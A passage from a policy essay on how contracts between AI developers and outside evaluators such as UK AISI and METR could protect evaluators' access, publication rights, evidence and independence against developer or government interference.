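A contract with a developer can't bind the White House, but it can stop a short interruption from becoming permanent. It should cover several model releases, because access that lasts only a few months may end just before an important model is released. The contract should also stay in force while the parties negotiate its replacement, a protection that NAMRU-2 lacked.

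A **notice** period of, say, 90 days would protect a team against a developer that changes its mind, but not against a government order like the one of June 2026. For such cases, the developer could promise to tell the evaluator about any government order or request the same day, where the law allows, and to apply for a licence on the evaluator's behalf. If the evaluator knows it is waiting for an American review, it can at least complain to the right people.

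The contract should list specific **grounds for ending access**, such as a serious security breach, a legal prohibition or concealed work for a competitor, and should exclude unfavourable findings. OpenAI has already accepted that exclusion for redactions in Apollo's case and could extend it to ending access. The contract should also limit any suspension to the affected work, unlike Anthropic's general pause on outside cyber tests in July.

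**Publication** terms have improved. METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found (*Clarifying METR's auditing role*). Its 2026 report on four developers opens with a statement on whether redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. That is a good minimum, because readers can judge a report with gaps if they know the gaps are there. In October METR also asked developers for private staff interviews and timely publication.

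Evaluators could borrow another rule from financial auditing. An American listed company that dismisses its auditor must announce it within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the auditor. A similar clause in an AI evaluation contract would make it harder to dismiss an evaluator quietly.

**Data custody** determines what an evaluator keeps if it loses access. If all its notes are on the developer's computers, as in the summer pilot at OpenAI, it could lose its evidence too. If it keeps the records itself, the developer has to trust its security. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes the nonprofit's precautions, including approved devices, physical security keys and controls that let researchers read transcripts only from models they have permission to see. Even so, attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026 and later probed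 its systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. To preserve its evidence without sending it abroad, a foreign team could leave a sealed copy of its records with a law firm or other custodian in the host state.

The contract should specify who pays if a test harms a third party, and who is responsible for securing each part of the set-up. OpenAI (2026) blamed that summer's incidents at two testing partners on a combination of test configurations, controls and more capable models, so liability could easily fall on both sides. A private evaluator could buy insurance, and UK AISI could waive its state immunity for a defined set of claims. The waiver would address the complaint that a foreign government can cause damage in America without paying for it.

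Finally, the parties could name a **substitute evaluator** in the host state. If a legal order excluded UK AISI, an American nonprofit could take over immediately, provided it already had the test designs and had practised with them. Without practice, its scores might not be comparable with UK AISI's, because evaluators still set up their tests in different ways. METR staff have contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations (METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025)), but such a standard doesn't make two teams' scores match. Naming a substitute also weakens the original team's position, since a developer or government would lose less by excluding it. The contract could reduce this risk by letting the substitute step in only while a legal order excludes the original team.

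### What it costs to reassure the host

Some reassuring terms reduce an evaluator's independence only slightly. Escorts, company laptops and a ban on working for competitors are inconvenient, but a team can still reach and publish an honest conclusion under them. Letting the company control whom the team interviews, who joins it and what it publishes is much more damaging, because the company can then steer the result without editing the report.

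An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill can still criticise it publicly. In May 2026 METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, and criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on. Five months later Anthropic gave METR its highest tier of access. METR was unusually free to speak, because it doesn't accept payment for this work and had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. A small evaluator that lives on fees from two developers would take a bigger risk by criticising one of them.

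Reassuring a government is harder than reassuring a company. Washington might let British testers stay if they hired only Americans, worked in the United States and showed their results to American officials first. Britain could accept the first two terms and lose mainly expertise and convenience. It could also let American officials see the results slightly earlier, which might prevent the kind of resentment that NAMRU-2 caused. But if American officials could also decide which results British ministers may read, Britain would be paying for tests it could no longer use to learn of dangers in an American model.
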